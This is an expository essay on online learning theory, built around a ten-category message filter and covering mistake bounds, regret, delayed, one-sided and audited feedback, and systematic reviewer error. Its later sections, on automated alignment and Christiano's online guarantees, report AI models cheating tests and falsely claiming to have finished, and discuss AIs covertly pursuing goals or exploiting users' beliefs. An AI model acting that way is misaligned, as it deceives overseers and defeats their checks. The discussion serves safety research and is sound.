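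The operator can add every rule that differs from one of the original ten in a single category. The enlarged class has 56 rules, so halving makes at most five mistakes. This works because the filter has only ten possible inputs and the missing rule is close to one already in the class. Enlarging the class doesn't help with a reviewer's occasional slips, because no fixed rule can give the same category both labels.

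### Following a rule that changes

Weighted majority tolerates scattered wrong labels by giving a lot of weight to the past, which makes it slow to adapt to a real change. Suppose category 7 is 10% of the traffic and stays harmless until message 900,000, when fraudsters take it over. The counters then show 90,000 harmless labels. The remaining 10,000 messages from category 7 are all harmful, and the filter lets them all through.

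Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is to stop lowering a rule's weight once it falls below a set fraction of the average, so that the rule can recover quickly if it becomes correct. The learner doesn't need to know when the changes happen or how many there will be. With β = 0.5 and a threshold of 5% of the average weight, their theorem implies that the filter makes at most 41 mistakes in each period in which one rule fits all the labels. One takeover makes two periods, so the filter makes at most 82 mistakes, compared with 10,000.

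If the correct rule changes every month for a year, the same theorem allows 492 mistakes. The larger class, which has a separate labelling for each month, has a bound of 120, but to use it the operator must know that the rule changes only at the start of a month.

Blum gives a similar result for filters that look for suspicious words. With a vocabulary of n words, a variant of Winnow that never lets a word's weight fall below one half makes O(log n) mistakes for each word added to the list of harmful ones. Working through his proof for 10,000 words gives at most about 76 mistakes per added word, plus four. Fraudsters who keep inventing words can still cause mistakes indefinitely.

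Other guarantees limit how fast the data change instead of counting the changes. An algorithm in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) chooses the rule that best fits a recent window of examples, uses it for the next window and then starts again. A long window averages out wrong labels, while a short one contains fewer out-of-date examples, so the algorithm sets the length from a noise rate η and a drift rate Δ, which the operator has to supply. Δ limits how far the probability distribution of labelled examples can move from one example to the next. The resulting error rate exceeds that of the best current rule by roughly

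$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\Delta}{1-2\eta}},$$

where d measures the complexity of the class. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, d = 10, Δ = one in a million and η = 1% give an excess of about 0.3%, or 3,200 mistakes in a million messages. This is a rate, so the total grows with the traffic. The guarantee also depends on a probability distribution that changes slowly, and fraudsters who switch to category 7 overnight would violate that assumption.

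### Regret: nearly as good as the best rule

When nobody can limit the contradictions or the changes, theorists usually bound regret instead of mistakes. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the single rule in the class that turns out to have the lowest total loss. If each mistake counts as a loss of one, a learner that makes 31,000 mistakes when the best rule would have made 30,000 has a regret of 1,000.

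Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any finite class there is a learner whose expected regret over T messages is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N},$$

whatever the labels are. With 1,024 rules and a million messages, this is about 1,860. Average regret per message falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. An infinite class has a similar bound if its Littlestone dimension is finite, but a class with infinite dimension, such as cut-offs on a continuous risk score, has no useful one.

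The learner must randomize, and the label must not depend on the learner's prediction. Otherwise an adversary could contradict every prediction, as in the two-rule example above, and make regret grow in proportion to T. A deployment breaks the second condition if reviewers see the filter's prediction before they choose a label.

A regret bound is much harder to refute than a mistake bound because it requires so few assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee any absolute level of reliability. In the invoice example, a filter that always calls category 4 harmless delivers all 30,000 fake invoices, yet it has zero regret on that category because no rule over categories would do better.

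Comparing suppliers by their regret bounds can favour the worse filter. A filter that chooses between only two rules, "always harmful" and "always harmless", has a regret bound of about 590, less than a third of the bound for all 1,024 rules. If half the traffic is harmful, it can still be wrong on 500,000 messages. A regret bound therefore needs to come with evidence of how many mistakes the best rule makes.

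### Mistakes are counted against the revealed labels

All these bounds apply to disagreements with the labels the learner receives, even when those labels are wrong. In the trace at the start, the filter correctly predicted "harmless" for the first message from category 5, but this counted as a mistake. If the filter later predicts "harmful" and a reviewer wrongly agrees, the prediction counts as a success.

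The number of times the predictor disagrees with the labels can differ from its number of real mistakes by at most the number of wrong labels. If 10,000 labels are wrong, a bound of 24,100 disagreements allows up to 34,100 real mistakes.

Random errors are much less damaging than this worst case suggests. Ben-David and colleagues also consider a correct rule whose labels reach the learner with independent random errors, each label being wrong with probability at most γ < 1/2. For a finite class, they prove that the expected number of real mistakes can be kept to

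$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With 1% of labels wrong, the filter is expected to make fewer than nine real mistakes in a million messages, even though reviewers make about 10,000. With 25% wrong, it is expected to make at most 52. Correct labels eventually outnumber the wrong ones in every category, so the filter can become more reliable than its reviewers.

This requires the errors to be independent. If a reviewer misreads the policy in the same way every time, the filter can learn a wrong rule that fits all of the reviewer's labels.

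### Rules that leave some labels undetermined

Another possible repair is to predict a set of labels when the input doesn't determine a single one. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), both the rules and the learner give each input a set of possible labels. In one of her examples, physics limits where a car can go next, but the driver chooses among the possibilities. She uses sets rather than probabilities because when a process keeps changing, it isn't always clear what the probability of a label would mean.

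A prediction is correct if it contains the revealed label and no label that the true rule excludes. Leaving out the revealed label is an overconfidence mistake, and including an excluded label is an underconfidence mistake. Without the second condition, a learner could avoid all mistakes by always answering "either".

Each of the filter's categories can now be always harmful, always harmless or either. A simple learner answers "either" for the first message in a category, then predicts only the labels it has seen there. If the category has one fixed label, the first answer is an underconfidence mistake and every later prediction is correct. If the category can be either, the first answer is correct, and the only mistake comes when the second label first appears. The filter makes at most one mistake per category, so its bound is still ten mistakes.

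Ten is an unusually good result. With ordinary rules and a finite set of labels, the best bound over T messages either stays constant or grows in proportion to T. Kosoy proves that set-valued rules add one more possibility, growth like √T up to logarithmic factors.

One of her examples shows where √T comes from. Suppose there are infinitely many categories, one of which is always harmful while all the others can be either. A category that has produced only harmful messages might be the special one, or it might not have produced its first harmless message yet. The learner can answer "either" until it has seen m harmful messages in a category and no harmless ones, and then switch to "harmful". It makes at most m underconfidence mistakes, all on the special category. Each overconfidence mistake occurs in a different category, after at least m messages from that category, so there are at most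 T/m. Setting m = √T gives at most 2√T mistakes, or 2,000 in a million messages.

The number of rules also gives a much weaker bound here. Kosoy shows that a class of N set-valued rules can have a bound as high as N − 1, so a supplier can't reuse the halving algorithm's bound of log2 N.

Set-valued rules can describe the mixed invoices accurately, but they don't sort them. The filter can answer "either" to all 100,000 messages in category 4 and be correct every time. Wrong labels cause a worse problem. If a reviewer labels even one category 5 message "harmful", the simple learner will answer "either" for category 5 from then on, whatever labels it receives later. Kosoy still assumes that the class contains a true rule and that every revealed label is one that rule allows. She leaves the case without a true rule open and reports that the standard methods don't seem to carry over to it.

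### When an AI cannot model its user

Kosoy has raised a related objection to her own proposed guarantee for an AI that learns what its user believes and acts accordingly. The guarantee is a regret bound, but unlike the filter's bound, it assumes realizability, meaning that the AI can form an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing.

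She is most worried about AIs of intermediate ability. Such a system might learn enough about its user to exploit some of the user's beliefs and be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but not understand the user well enough to know that it shouldn't. Her argument shows only that the theorem doesn't rule this out, not that it would happen. A regret bound that doesn't assume realizability wouldn't solve the problem, because matching the best available model is little protection if every available model is badly wrong about the user.

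Kosoy therefore suggests a second guarantee, which would hold even without an accurate model, that the AI does no worse than a fairly safe baseline policy. She picks a future event and compares a history in which the baseline policy runs until the event with one in which the AI does. After the event, both histories follow the policy that is best by the user's own beliefs. The AI is dangerous to the extent that its history has lower expected utility than the baseline's. Without the switch at the event, an AI could pass the test by doing no immediate harm while destroying options that a better system could have used later.

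Kosoy thinks this may be achievable because an AI can test its predictions of the user's answers on questions drawn from a fixed distribution, without assuming that any of its models is correct. It could take only the actions that this evidence shows to be safe and otherwise follow the baseline. But the evidence is useful only if the user's answers change slowly, which she thinks is probably unrealistic. She also notes that the AI could become certain how a user would answer a question, but could never be certain that no rebuttal would change that answer.

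## Does a true label follow every prediction?

The bound of ten mistakes also assumes that the filter receives the true label of each message before the next one arrives. Few deployments work this way. Depending on how a real filter gets its labels, the bound may stay at ten, grow a hundredfold, or no longer exist.

### Frozen predictors

Bun and colleagues define a mistake bound as a property of a learning algorithm. Once the algorithm is frozen, it keeps using the last rule it learned, and the theorem does not limit how many mistakes that rule makes.

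Suppose the operator trains the ten-category filter on a week of messages, none of them from category 7, and then freezes it. The filter predicts "harmless" for any category it hasn't seen. If category 7 is harmful and makes up 10% of the next million messages, the frozen filter delivers all 100,000 harmful messages from that category, while a filter that kept learning would deliver one. Fraudsters who notice can send only category 7 messages, so no finite M bounds the frozen filter's mistakes.

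A frozen filter can be perfect if it has learned the right label for all ten categories. A training log in which every category appears is evidence that it has. A low count of training mistakes is not, and can mislead. A filter with zero mistakes might have seen only three categories during the training week, all harmless, while ten mistakes would prove that it had seen all ten, because it never errs twice on the same category. A frozen neural network has no short list of categories to check, so its supplier has to estimate its error rate from labelled examples.

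Suppliers do replace frozen systems from time to time. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) model AI development as a series of agents, each released with fixed capabilities and eventually superseded. If the supplier trains each release on labels from the previous one, the series does learn, but slowly. With a new release every 100,000 messages, a category that first appears just after a release can cause 100,000 mistakes. An adversary who introduces one new category after each of ten releases can make the filter wrong on all one million messages, even though the labels are realizable and the supplier uses every one of them.

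### Late labels

The latency k is the number of predictions a learner makes before it can use the label of an earlier one. Suppose k is 500, so the label of message 1 first helps the filter with message 501. The halving algorithm's list of rules doesn't change while it waits for a label, so it gives the same answer to every message from a new category and can be wrong 500 times. An adversary who sends 500 messages from category 1, then 500 from category 2, and so on, causes 5,000 mistakes in the first 5,000 messages, which is 0.5% of a million.

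The same multiplication works for any learner with mistake bound M. The operator runs k copies of the learner and gives them the messages in turn. With k = 500, copy 1 handles messages 1, 501, 1,001 and so on, and each label reaches it before its next message. Every copy therefore works under the original protocol and makes at most M mistakes, so the total is at most kM.

The ten-category filter can halve its maximum number of mistakes, to 250 per category or 2,500 in all, by alternating between "harmful" and "harmless" until a category's first label arrives. No deterministic filter can guarantee fewer, because the adversary can always declare whichever label the filter gave less often. An operator may still dislike a filter that delivers every second message from a category nobody has checked.

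Delay causes far fewer mistakes when the messages are independent random draws. A category that makes up a share q of the traffic appears on average 499q times in the 499 messages after its first one. The ten shares add up to one, so the expected total is at most 10 + 499 = 509 mistakes, about a tenth of the worst case. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) reports the same pattern for regret. Delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones. Mesterharm's *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* likewise gives separate methods for the two cases, each of which adapts an ordinary online learner to handle delay. An assessor who sees a small allowance for delay should ask whether it assumes random inputs.

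A latency of 500 is short by commercial standards. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) describes a shop that recommends ebooks a customer will finish within 90 days of buying them, so the outcome is unknown for 90 days. In a popular recommender system, the paper adds, even a week's delay might mean millions of predictions for one new item without any feedback. If the filter handles all of its million messages before the first label arrives, it is a frozen predictor the whole time it is in use, even if its software can learn.

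Operators can shorten the wait by learning from an early signal, such as whether the recipient has complained within an hour. The bound then limits the number of disagreements with that signal, and a fraud that victims notice only after a month will look harmless. The delay itself may be informative if complaints about harmful messages tend to come quickly. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), which studies delayed or censored labels, uses the delay as a signal in this way to prove one of its results.

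### Random audits

Some labels never come because nobody has time to check every prediction. Suppose a reviewer checks each prediction independently with probability p, and the learner updates only when a check finds a mistake. How many mistakes can the learner make in total?

- Take a learner with mistake bound M that changes only after mistakes, as the version of halving described earlier does. The mistakes that the reviewer catches form a realizable sequence on which the learner is wrong every time, so there can be at most M of them.
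- Each mistake has probability p of being one the reviewer catches. On average, therefore, the learner makes 1/p mistakes up to and including the next caught one.
- After M caught mistakes the learner can make no more, since the reviewer might catch the next one and bring the number to M + 1.

Hence

$$\text{expected number of mistakes} \;\le\; M \times \frac{1}{p} \;=\; \frac{M}{p}.$$

With M = 10 and 1% of predictions checked, this is 1,000 mistakes, or about 100 for each category, averaged over the reviewer's random choices. Against the worst sequence, about one run in twenty would have more than 1,570 mistakes.

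The adversary may know the algorithm, the value of p and every past audit, but when choosing a message must not know whether the reviewer will check it. An operator who checks every hundredth message also reviews 1% of the traffic, but a fraudster who works out the pattern can send harmless-looking newcomers as every hundredth message and a harmful category the rest of the time. The filter then makes 990,000 mistakes in a million messages, and the reviewer sees none of them.

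The proof also assumes that every message has at least probability p of being checked. If reviewers check only messages that look suspicious, a category of harmful messages that looks innocent may have almost no chance of being checked, and p in the formula must be this smallest chance. If reviewers stop checking when they are busy, p is zero during those periods.

Randomly checking 1% of a million messages takes about 10,000 reviews. Reviewing just the first message from each of the ten categories takes ten reviews and restores the bound of ten mistakes. But a reviewer who stops there will never notice if category 7 later becomes harmful, whereas random audits will eventually reveal the change.

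Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, propose a compromise in which the learner requests a label only when it judges the label worth having. If one rule is strictly better than the others on average, their method uses at most roughly √T labels over T rounds, or about 1,000 in a million. In the worst case, it uses as many labels as it needs to keep the best possible regret guarantee, but that guarantee does not by itself limit the number of mistakes.

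### One-sided feedback

Audits miss labels at random, but a message filter is more likely to miss the labels of messages it blocks, because recipients complain about harmful messages that reach them and nobody reads the blocked ones. Theorists call this one-sided feedback "apple tasting", after a model that Helmbold, Littlestone and Long published in 2000. A sorter who throws an apple away instead of tasting it never learns whether it was rotten, just as nobody finds out whether a message was harmful if the filter blocks it instead of delivering it.

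The filter therefore receives a label when it delivers a harmful message, but not when it blocks a harmless one. Suppose the halving algorithm breaks ties towards "harmful", and category 5 is harmless and makes up 20% of the traffic. The filter blocks the first message in this category, receives no label, keeps the same list of rules and blocks the next one too. It makes 200,000 mistakes on this category, but would have made only one with full feedback.

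Breaking ties towards "harmless" solves the problem. The filter delivers the first message from each new category, learns the category's label and is right from then on. It makes at most ten mistakes, so the bound still holds, but each mistake is a harmful message that reaches its target. A filter that could hold a message until a reviewer had labelled it would avoid these mistakes.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Apple Tasting*. Their learner delivers a message whenever at least one surviving rule classifies it as harmless. Its only possible mistake is to deliver a harmful message, which reveals the label and eliminates at least one rule. The learner therefore makes at most N − 1 mistakes with a class of N rules, however long the sequence is, so every finite class still has a finite bound.

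That bound may still be much larger than the one for full feedback:

| What the operator knows | Mistakes with full feedback | Mistakes with one-sided feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the ten categories | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one of ten categories is harmful | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly one of ten categories is harmless | 1 | 9 |
| Exactly one sender, out of an unlimited number, is harmless | 1 | between 125 and about 2,000 in a million messages |

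The second and third rows differ only in which label is rare. If only one category is harmful, the filter can deliver everything until a complaint identifies that category. If only one is harmless, a filter that blocks everything never finds it, so the filter has to try the categories one by one and may deliver from nine harmful ones first.

If the number of senders is unlimited, the filter can't test them all, but it can block each sender until it has seen, say, 1,000 messages from them, and then deliver one as a test. The harmless sender loses at most 1,000 messages before the test. Each harmful sender must send at least 1,000 messages before one gets through, so at most 1,000 harmful messages get through in a million. In general, the filter makes at most about 2√T mistakes over T messages. Raman and colleagues prove that no learner, even a randomized one, can guarantee fewer than √T/8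 expected mistakes. A bound that grows with √T is not a mistake bound in the original sense, but the error rate it allows still falls towards zero as T grows.

Raman and colleagues identify exactly which classes behave this way by trimming the mistake tree so that a path ends as soon as it contains w branches labelled "harmless", where w is the tree's width. They define the effective width of a class as the smallest w for which these trees cannot be arbitrarily deep. When there is one harmless sender among infinitely many, a tree of width one can be arbitrarily deep, because each level can use a new sender and a path ends only at a "harmless" branch. A tree of width two has at most one level, so the effective width is two.

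For any class, the best expected number of mistakes then follows one of three patterns:

- If the effective width is one, the number stays constant as T grows. Every finite class is of this kind.
- If the effective width is finite but greater than one, it grows in proportion to √T.
- If the effective width is infinite, it grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is useless. This happens exactly when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, as it is for cut-offs on a continuous risk score.

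A supplier whose learner was built for full feedback can convert it by a method of Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. Suppose that, with full feedback, the learner delivers at most M₊ harmful messages and blocks at most M₋ harmless ones. The converted filter follows its advice, except that it delivers a message the learner would block with probability √(M₋/T). The expected number of mistakes is at most

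$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T\,M_-}.$$

Half of the square-root term counts harmless messages blocked before a random delivery exposes each error, as in the audit argument. The other half counts harmful messages that the random deliveries let through. For a ten-category filter that blocks new categories, M₊ is zero and M₋ is ten, so the filter delivers about 0.3% of the messages it would otherwise block, and the bound is about 6,300 mistakes. Changing how the filter breaks ties brings the bound back to ten, so the general method can be far from the best for a particular class.

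If staff can open the quarantine, they can check a random 1% of blocked messages without delivering any, and the audit formula limits the expected total to 1,000. In other applications, no such check is possible. Raman and colleagues give the example of a court that keeps a person in prison because it predicts that they will commit another crime. Nobody can later check whether that person would have reoffended if released, so no audit can supply the missing label.

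### Doing without randomness

A guarantee for a randomized learner limits only the expected number of mistakes, and it can fail if the adversary can predict the random choices. Until recently, nobody knew whether one-sided feedback made randomness necessary outside a few special classes. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, proved that it doesn't. If a class has Littlestone dimension L, their deterministic learner makes at most

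$$O\!\left(\sqrt{L\,T\log T}\right)$$

mistakes in T rounds, where the O leaves out a constant factor. The learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

For some classes, no deterministic learner can improve on O(√(LT log T)) by more than a constant factor, while a randomized learner can always achieve O(√(LT)). In those classes, a bound that holds with certainty is therefore larger by a factor of √(log T), which is about 3.7 for a million messages. The general guarantee covers every class with finite L, but for the ten-category filter it is again much weaker than the direct argument, which gives a deterministic bound of ten.

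The number of mistakes rises sharply when no rule fits every label. Suppose 1,000 labels in a million contradict the best rule, and the class's mistake bound grows with √T. Chase and Mehalel's results then give about 2,000 mistakes for the best randomized learner and about 32,000 for the best deterministic one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For classes with effective width one, both kinds of learner make mistakes roughly in proportion to the number of contradicting labels.

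Even the ten-category filter needs a different design to achieve that. Earlier, a table that stored the latest label for each category recovered from a reviewer's slip after one more mistake, but it doesn't recover with one-sided feedback. If a recipient wrongly reports the first message from category 5 as harmful, the filter blocks the category, receives no more labels for it, and then blocks about 200,000 harmless messages.

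An operator who expects at most three wrong labels can set the filter to block a category only after four reports of harm. The filter then never blocks a harmless category. It delivers at most four messages from each harmful category, plus one for each message wrongly reported as harmless, so it makes at most 43 real mistakes in total. But no fixed number of reports protects against a change of policy. If a blocked category becomes harmless, the filter will receive no evidence of the change unless it sometimes delivers a message from that category or someone checks the quarantine.

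If nobody can limit the number of contradictions, the available guarantee is again a bound on regret. For N rules and T messages, Raman and colleagues give a randomized algorithm whose expected regret under one-sided feedback is at most 3√(T ln N). With 1,024 rules and a million messages, this bound is about 7,900, compared with 1,860 when every label arrives.

### Choosing what to look at next

In all these results, the adversary decides which message comes next. But an operator with a backlog can choose the order, and so can an employer who picks which applicants to interview. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study this case in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*. The learner receives n inputs at the start, predicts their labels in an order it chooses, and still sees a true label only after one of the two predictions.

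A filter that chooses the order in which it classifies a backlog of messages makes at most one mistake when the true rule is a cut-off on a continuous risk score. No learner has a finite bound for this rule when the adversary sets the order. The filter starts with the lowest score and works upwards, delivering each message until one turns out to be harmful. It then blocks all the remaining messages, because their scores are higher.

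Finding a single harmless sender remains hard. Devale and colleagues consider a backlog of d messages from each of d senders, at most one of whom is harmless. Testing only a few senders risks blocking all d messages from the harmless one, but each test of a harmful sender delivers a harmful message. They prove that any learner makes at least 2d²/(3d + 1) mistakes on average in the worst case, or about 666 for a thousand senders with a thousand messages each.

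They find four possible patterns, while Raman and colleagues found three. As n grows, the best expected number of mistakes can stay constant, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. These results apply to a fixed collection of inputs, so a supplier can't use them for a filter that has to handle each message as it arrives.

### Being told only "right" or "wrong"

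Learning that a prediction was wrong reveals the right answer only when there are two labels. Suppose the filter must send each category of message to one of 20 departments, and a department that receives the wrong message rejects it without naming the right one. The filter may try 19 wrong departments before it finds the right one, so it can make 190 mistakes on ten categories. If each rejection named the correct department, it would make at most ten. Trying the departments in random order lowers the average to at most 95, provided the adversary cannot predict the order.

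Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, show that this increase is close to the general one. With c possible labels, right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the best mistake bound by at most a constant times c for randomized learners. Earlier work had established a limit of a constant times c log c for deterministic learners. Each limit is tight for some hypothesis classes. The increase matters for a predictor that chooses among thousands of answers and learns only whether the user liked the one it gave.

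### When the people who supply the labels are wrong

All the forms of feedback so far omit or delay true labels. A reviewer can also supply a label on time after every prediction but get some of the labels wrong. Independent random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors do not.

Suppose category 6 consists of fraudulent invoices so well made that every reviewer labels them "harmless", and suppose the reviewers label the other nine categories correctly. These labels fit one of the 1,024 rules, so the sequence of labels that the filter receives is realizable and, by the theorem, the filter disagrees with its reviewers at most ten times. A search of the log for contradictions finds none. If category 6 is 10% of the traffic, the filter delivers about 100,000 fraudulent invoices, and a filter that learned faster would only copy the reviewers' error sooner.

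Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of error threatens a prominent plan for making advanced AI safe, in which AI agents do more and more of the safety research. Someone would have to judge that research, and they believe much of it consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is "systematically flawed". One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model says about a larger one. Another is combining ten papers that all rest on the same unproved assumption, since a reviewer may mistake them for ten independent pieces of evidence. They write that human approval on such tasks does not indicate that an answer is correct.

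They expect training to make matters worse. Rewarding an agent for research that reviewers approve discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any a human would make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. Agents built from the same model share training data and methods, so their errors are likely to coincide, and asking a second agent may add little.

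The paper offers an argument and some examples, but doesn't measure how often reviewers go wrong. It reports that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that current models often produce misleading work, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers will miss it, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could recognise a false claim of success. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder tasks, and the definition they use already assumes that human judgement fails on those. It is still unclear how much safety research fits the definition.

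Their proposals for future experiments suggest how an assessor could look for systematic error in an ordinary deployment. Some tasks are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for an expert, and the expert's answers can show where the layperson goes wrong. For the message filter, the operator could have fraud investigators trace a random sample of messages to their senders, then compare the findings with the reviewers' labels. Hiring more reviewers and training them from the same manual would not serve the same purpose, because they would probably agree with one another about category 6.

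If the investigators' sample suggests that reviewers mislabel 2% of the traffic, an assessor should allow for about 20,000 real mistakes in a million messages on top of the theorem's ten. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned with whether an advanced AI is covertly pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody can yet check labels for that question the way the investigators do. Researchers can't safely release the system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, might produce better labels, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can combine evidence with correlated errors.

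## When the mistakes occur

If the class contains a correct rule and the filter receives the true label after every prediction, it makes at most ten mistakes in a million messages. The theorem limits the total number of mistakes but not when they occur, so they could all occur in the first ten messages, or one could still occur at message 1,000,000.

### Why the last mistake has no date

A supplier can't guarantee that the filter will make no mistakes after message n if two possible rules agree about category 1 but disagree about category 2. An adversary can send n messages from category 1 and then one from category 2, which the filter could misclassify because the first n messages don't reveal which rule is correct.

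- Both rules give every category 1 message the same label, so the filter sees the same n labels whichever rule is correct.
- A deterministic filter therefore reaches message n + 1 in the same state either way and makes the same prediction about category 2.
- The two rules disagree about category 2, so the prediction is wrong under one of them.
- That rule agrees with all n + 1 labels. The sequence is realizable, and its last message is a mistake.

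The argument works for any n and any deterministic learner. Randomizing doesn't help much, because the learner still predicts "harmful" at message n + 1 with the same probability under both rules, so it errs with probability at least one half under one of them.

Any class with three or more rules contains a pair that agree on one input and disagree on another. There are only two labels, so on any input at least two of any three rules agree, and because they are different rules, they must disagree on some other input. The only classes without such a pair are those with a single rule and those with two exactly opposite rules, such as "always harmful" and "always harmless", where the first label determines all the others.

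Late mistakes can also come in a burst. After n messages from category 1, the adversary can send one message from each of the other nine categories and contradict every prediction, causing nine mistakes in a row.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose nine harmless categories supply the first 899,999 messages, and the filter breaks ties towards "harmless". It classifies all of these messages correctly. By then the halving algorithm has two rules left, which differ only in how they label the tenth category. Message 900,000 is the first from that category, which is harmful. The two rules tie, so the filter delivers the message. It would avoid this mistake if it could decline to guess about an unfamiliar category. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) can do this by consulting a mentor.

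Long runs without a mistake are also less impressive than they look. Ten mistakes divide a million messages into at most eleven runs of correct predictions, so the longest run contains at least 90,909 messages. Every realizable sequence of a million messages therefore includes such a run, and several mistakes can still follow it.

The log of labels is more useful than the tally of mistakes because it shows how many rules remain. The halving proof applies from any message onward to the rules still on the list, so if R rules remain, the filter can make at most log2 R more mistakes. After half a million messages from category 1 alone, 512 rules remain and the filter can still make nine mistakes. After messages from nine categories it can make one more, and after messages from all ten it can make none. An operator can tell from the log when all ten categories have appeared, but can't know beforehand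 when that will happen.

The operator can infer more about the next message only by assuming something about how messages arrive. If the million messages came in a random order, a category with ten messages would have about a one in ten billion chance of first appearing among the last 100,000, and a category with only one message would have a 10% chance. But fraudsters don't send messages in a random order. Other work assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, as *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) does for a learner whose individual actions can cause irreparable harm.

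### Using up the mistakes in training

Mistakes made in training count toward the bound, which suggests making them before launch, when they do no harm. If nine categories have each caused a mistake in training, at most one mistake remains. This holds only if the filter retains everything it learned in training and continues to learn after launch.

A developer can rule out further mistakes by the ten-category filter with ten labelled messages, one from each category, whether or not the filter gets them wrong. If it makes only six mistakes on them, none remain, although subtracting six from ten would suggest that four do. The developer should instead count the rules still on the list.

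The same procedure works for other classes. The developer finds an input on which the remaining rules disagree, supplies its true label, strikes off the rules that were wrong, and repeats until the remaining rules agree on everything. The number of labels this takes can be very different from the mistake bound:

| What the class allows | Mistake bound | Labels that may be needed to rule out further mistakes |
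|---|---|---|
| Any labelling of the ten categories | 10 | 10 |
| One of 1,024 cut-offs on a grid of risk scores | 10 | 10 |
| Exactly one harmful sender among 50,000 | 1 | 49,999 |
| Exactly one harmful sender among an unlimited number | 1 | no finite number is enough |

The developer can always halve the list of possible cut-offs by asking for the label of the middle score, but a "harmless" label for a sender removes only one rule, so that search may have to cover almost every sender. The single mistake allowed by a bound of one can therefore be much harder to trigger early than the mistakes allowed by a bound of ten, even though the lower bound looks like a better warranty.

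A developer can use up all the relevant mistakes before deployment if they can list every kind of input that matters, obtain an example of each and label it correctly. A developer who can do all this could usually write down the correct rule and deploy that, without a learner or a mistake bound.

Most developers of real systems can't reproduce in advance every kind of input the system will meet. They can't include a type of fraud that nobody has invented yet, and their imitation of a known fraud may differ from the real thing in ways that affect a neural network reading the raw text. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when the inputs shift or an adversary chooses the worst possible prompt.

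The correct labels may also be unavailable. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers training a system on questions people can answer and then relying on it for questions they can't. Many models fit the training answers, including one that predicts what people would answer rather than what is true. He argues that if developers can never produce an example where people's answer differs from the truth, they can't test which of the two the system predicts. For the same reason, they can't elicit those mistakes during training so that the system learns from them.

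### Would an exhausted regret bound protect deployment?

In 2018, Christiano discussed the regret version of this proposal with Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, in comments on a public FAQ about Christiano's research plan. The plan was to build capable AI assistants by breaking hard tasks into easier subtasks and training a model on those. Christiano wanted a regret bound for the model because the mix of subtasks would change over time, and a regret bound requires no assumption about which inputs arrive.

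He cautioned that such a bound concerns average performance over a long sequence. A model trained for a while and then deployed could do arbitrarily badly until it received corrective data, which he thought would generally be impossible after a catastrophic failure. Dai replied with a bound of the form

$$2\sqrt{d\,\log(d)\,T},$$

where d is the number of options the learner compares and T is the number of predictions. If d is small, total regret grows roughly as √T. A model that had already reached the bound in training should then add only about 1/√T of regret per prediction after deployment, however much the inputs changed.

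Christiano agreed that this followed but called reaching the bound in training "extremely infeasible". Developers would have to know the exact bound, which they don't, and find every mistake the model could make.

Even if they managed it, the protection would be weaker than it sounds. Let B(T) be the regret bound after T messages, and suppose the filter launches after T messages with an actual regret of R. Over the next s messages,

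$$\text{filter's mistakes} \;\le\; \text{mistakes of the rule that was best in training} \;+\; B(T+s) - R.$$

This follows from applying the bound to all T + s messages and subtracting the mistakes made before launch. The best rule for the whole sequence can't make more mistakes in total than the rule that was best in training, so the bound still holds if we use the second rule's total instead.

Suppose B(T) = 2√T and the filter processes a million messages before launch and a million after. If it has exactly reached the bound at launch, R is 2,000 and B(T + s) is about 2,830, so the last two terms add about 830 mistakes. But the first term has no such limit. If category 7, at 10% of the traffic, turns harmful at launch, the rule that was best in training delivers 100,000 harmful messages, and the filter could do the same without violating the regret bound.

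A mistake bound avoids this problem when its assumptions hold, because the correct rule never errs and M is fixed. A filter that has made m mistakes can therefore make at most M − m more.

Dai then asked about a model whose regret is still 1,000 below its bound. It could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this. He said developers would have to run the task 1,001 times to guarantee one good result, but that this would probably still be a tiny part of the training.

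That reply makes sense for the task he had in mind, which was searching for inputs that make another model misbehave. A search that fails 10% of the time can be run again, and one success is enough to expose the fault. Christiano added that developers could freeze a promising model and search it for much longer. The argument holds only if some model in the comparison class can do the search well and there is feedback on how the searches went. The argument doesn't help a message filter, which can't take back a harmful message it has let through by classifying it again.

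Dai's last objection was that the parts of the system that learn from people could incur the rest of the regret their bound allows at any time after deployment. By then, human feedback might be far too slow for a fast AI. Developers would then have to hold the system back, at the risk of losing to competitors, or let it run without enough feedback.

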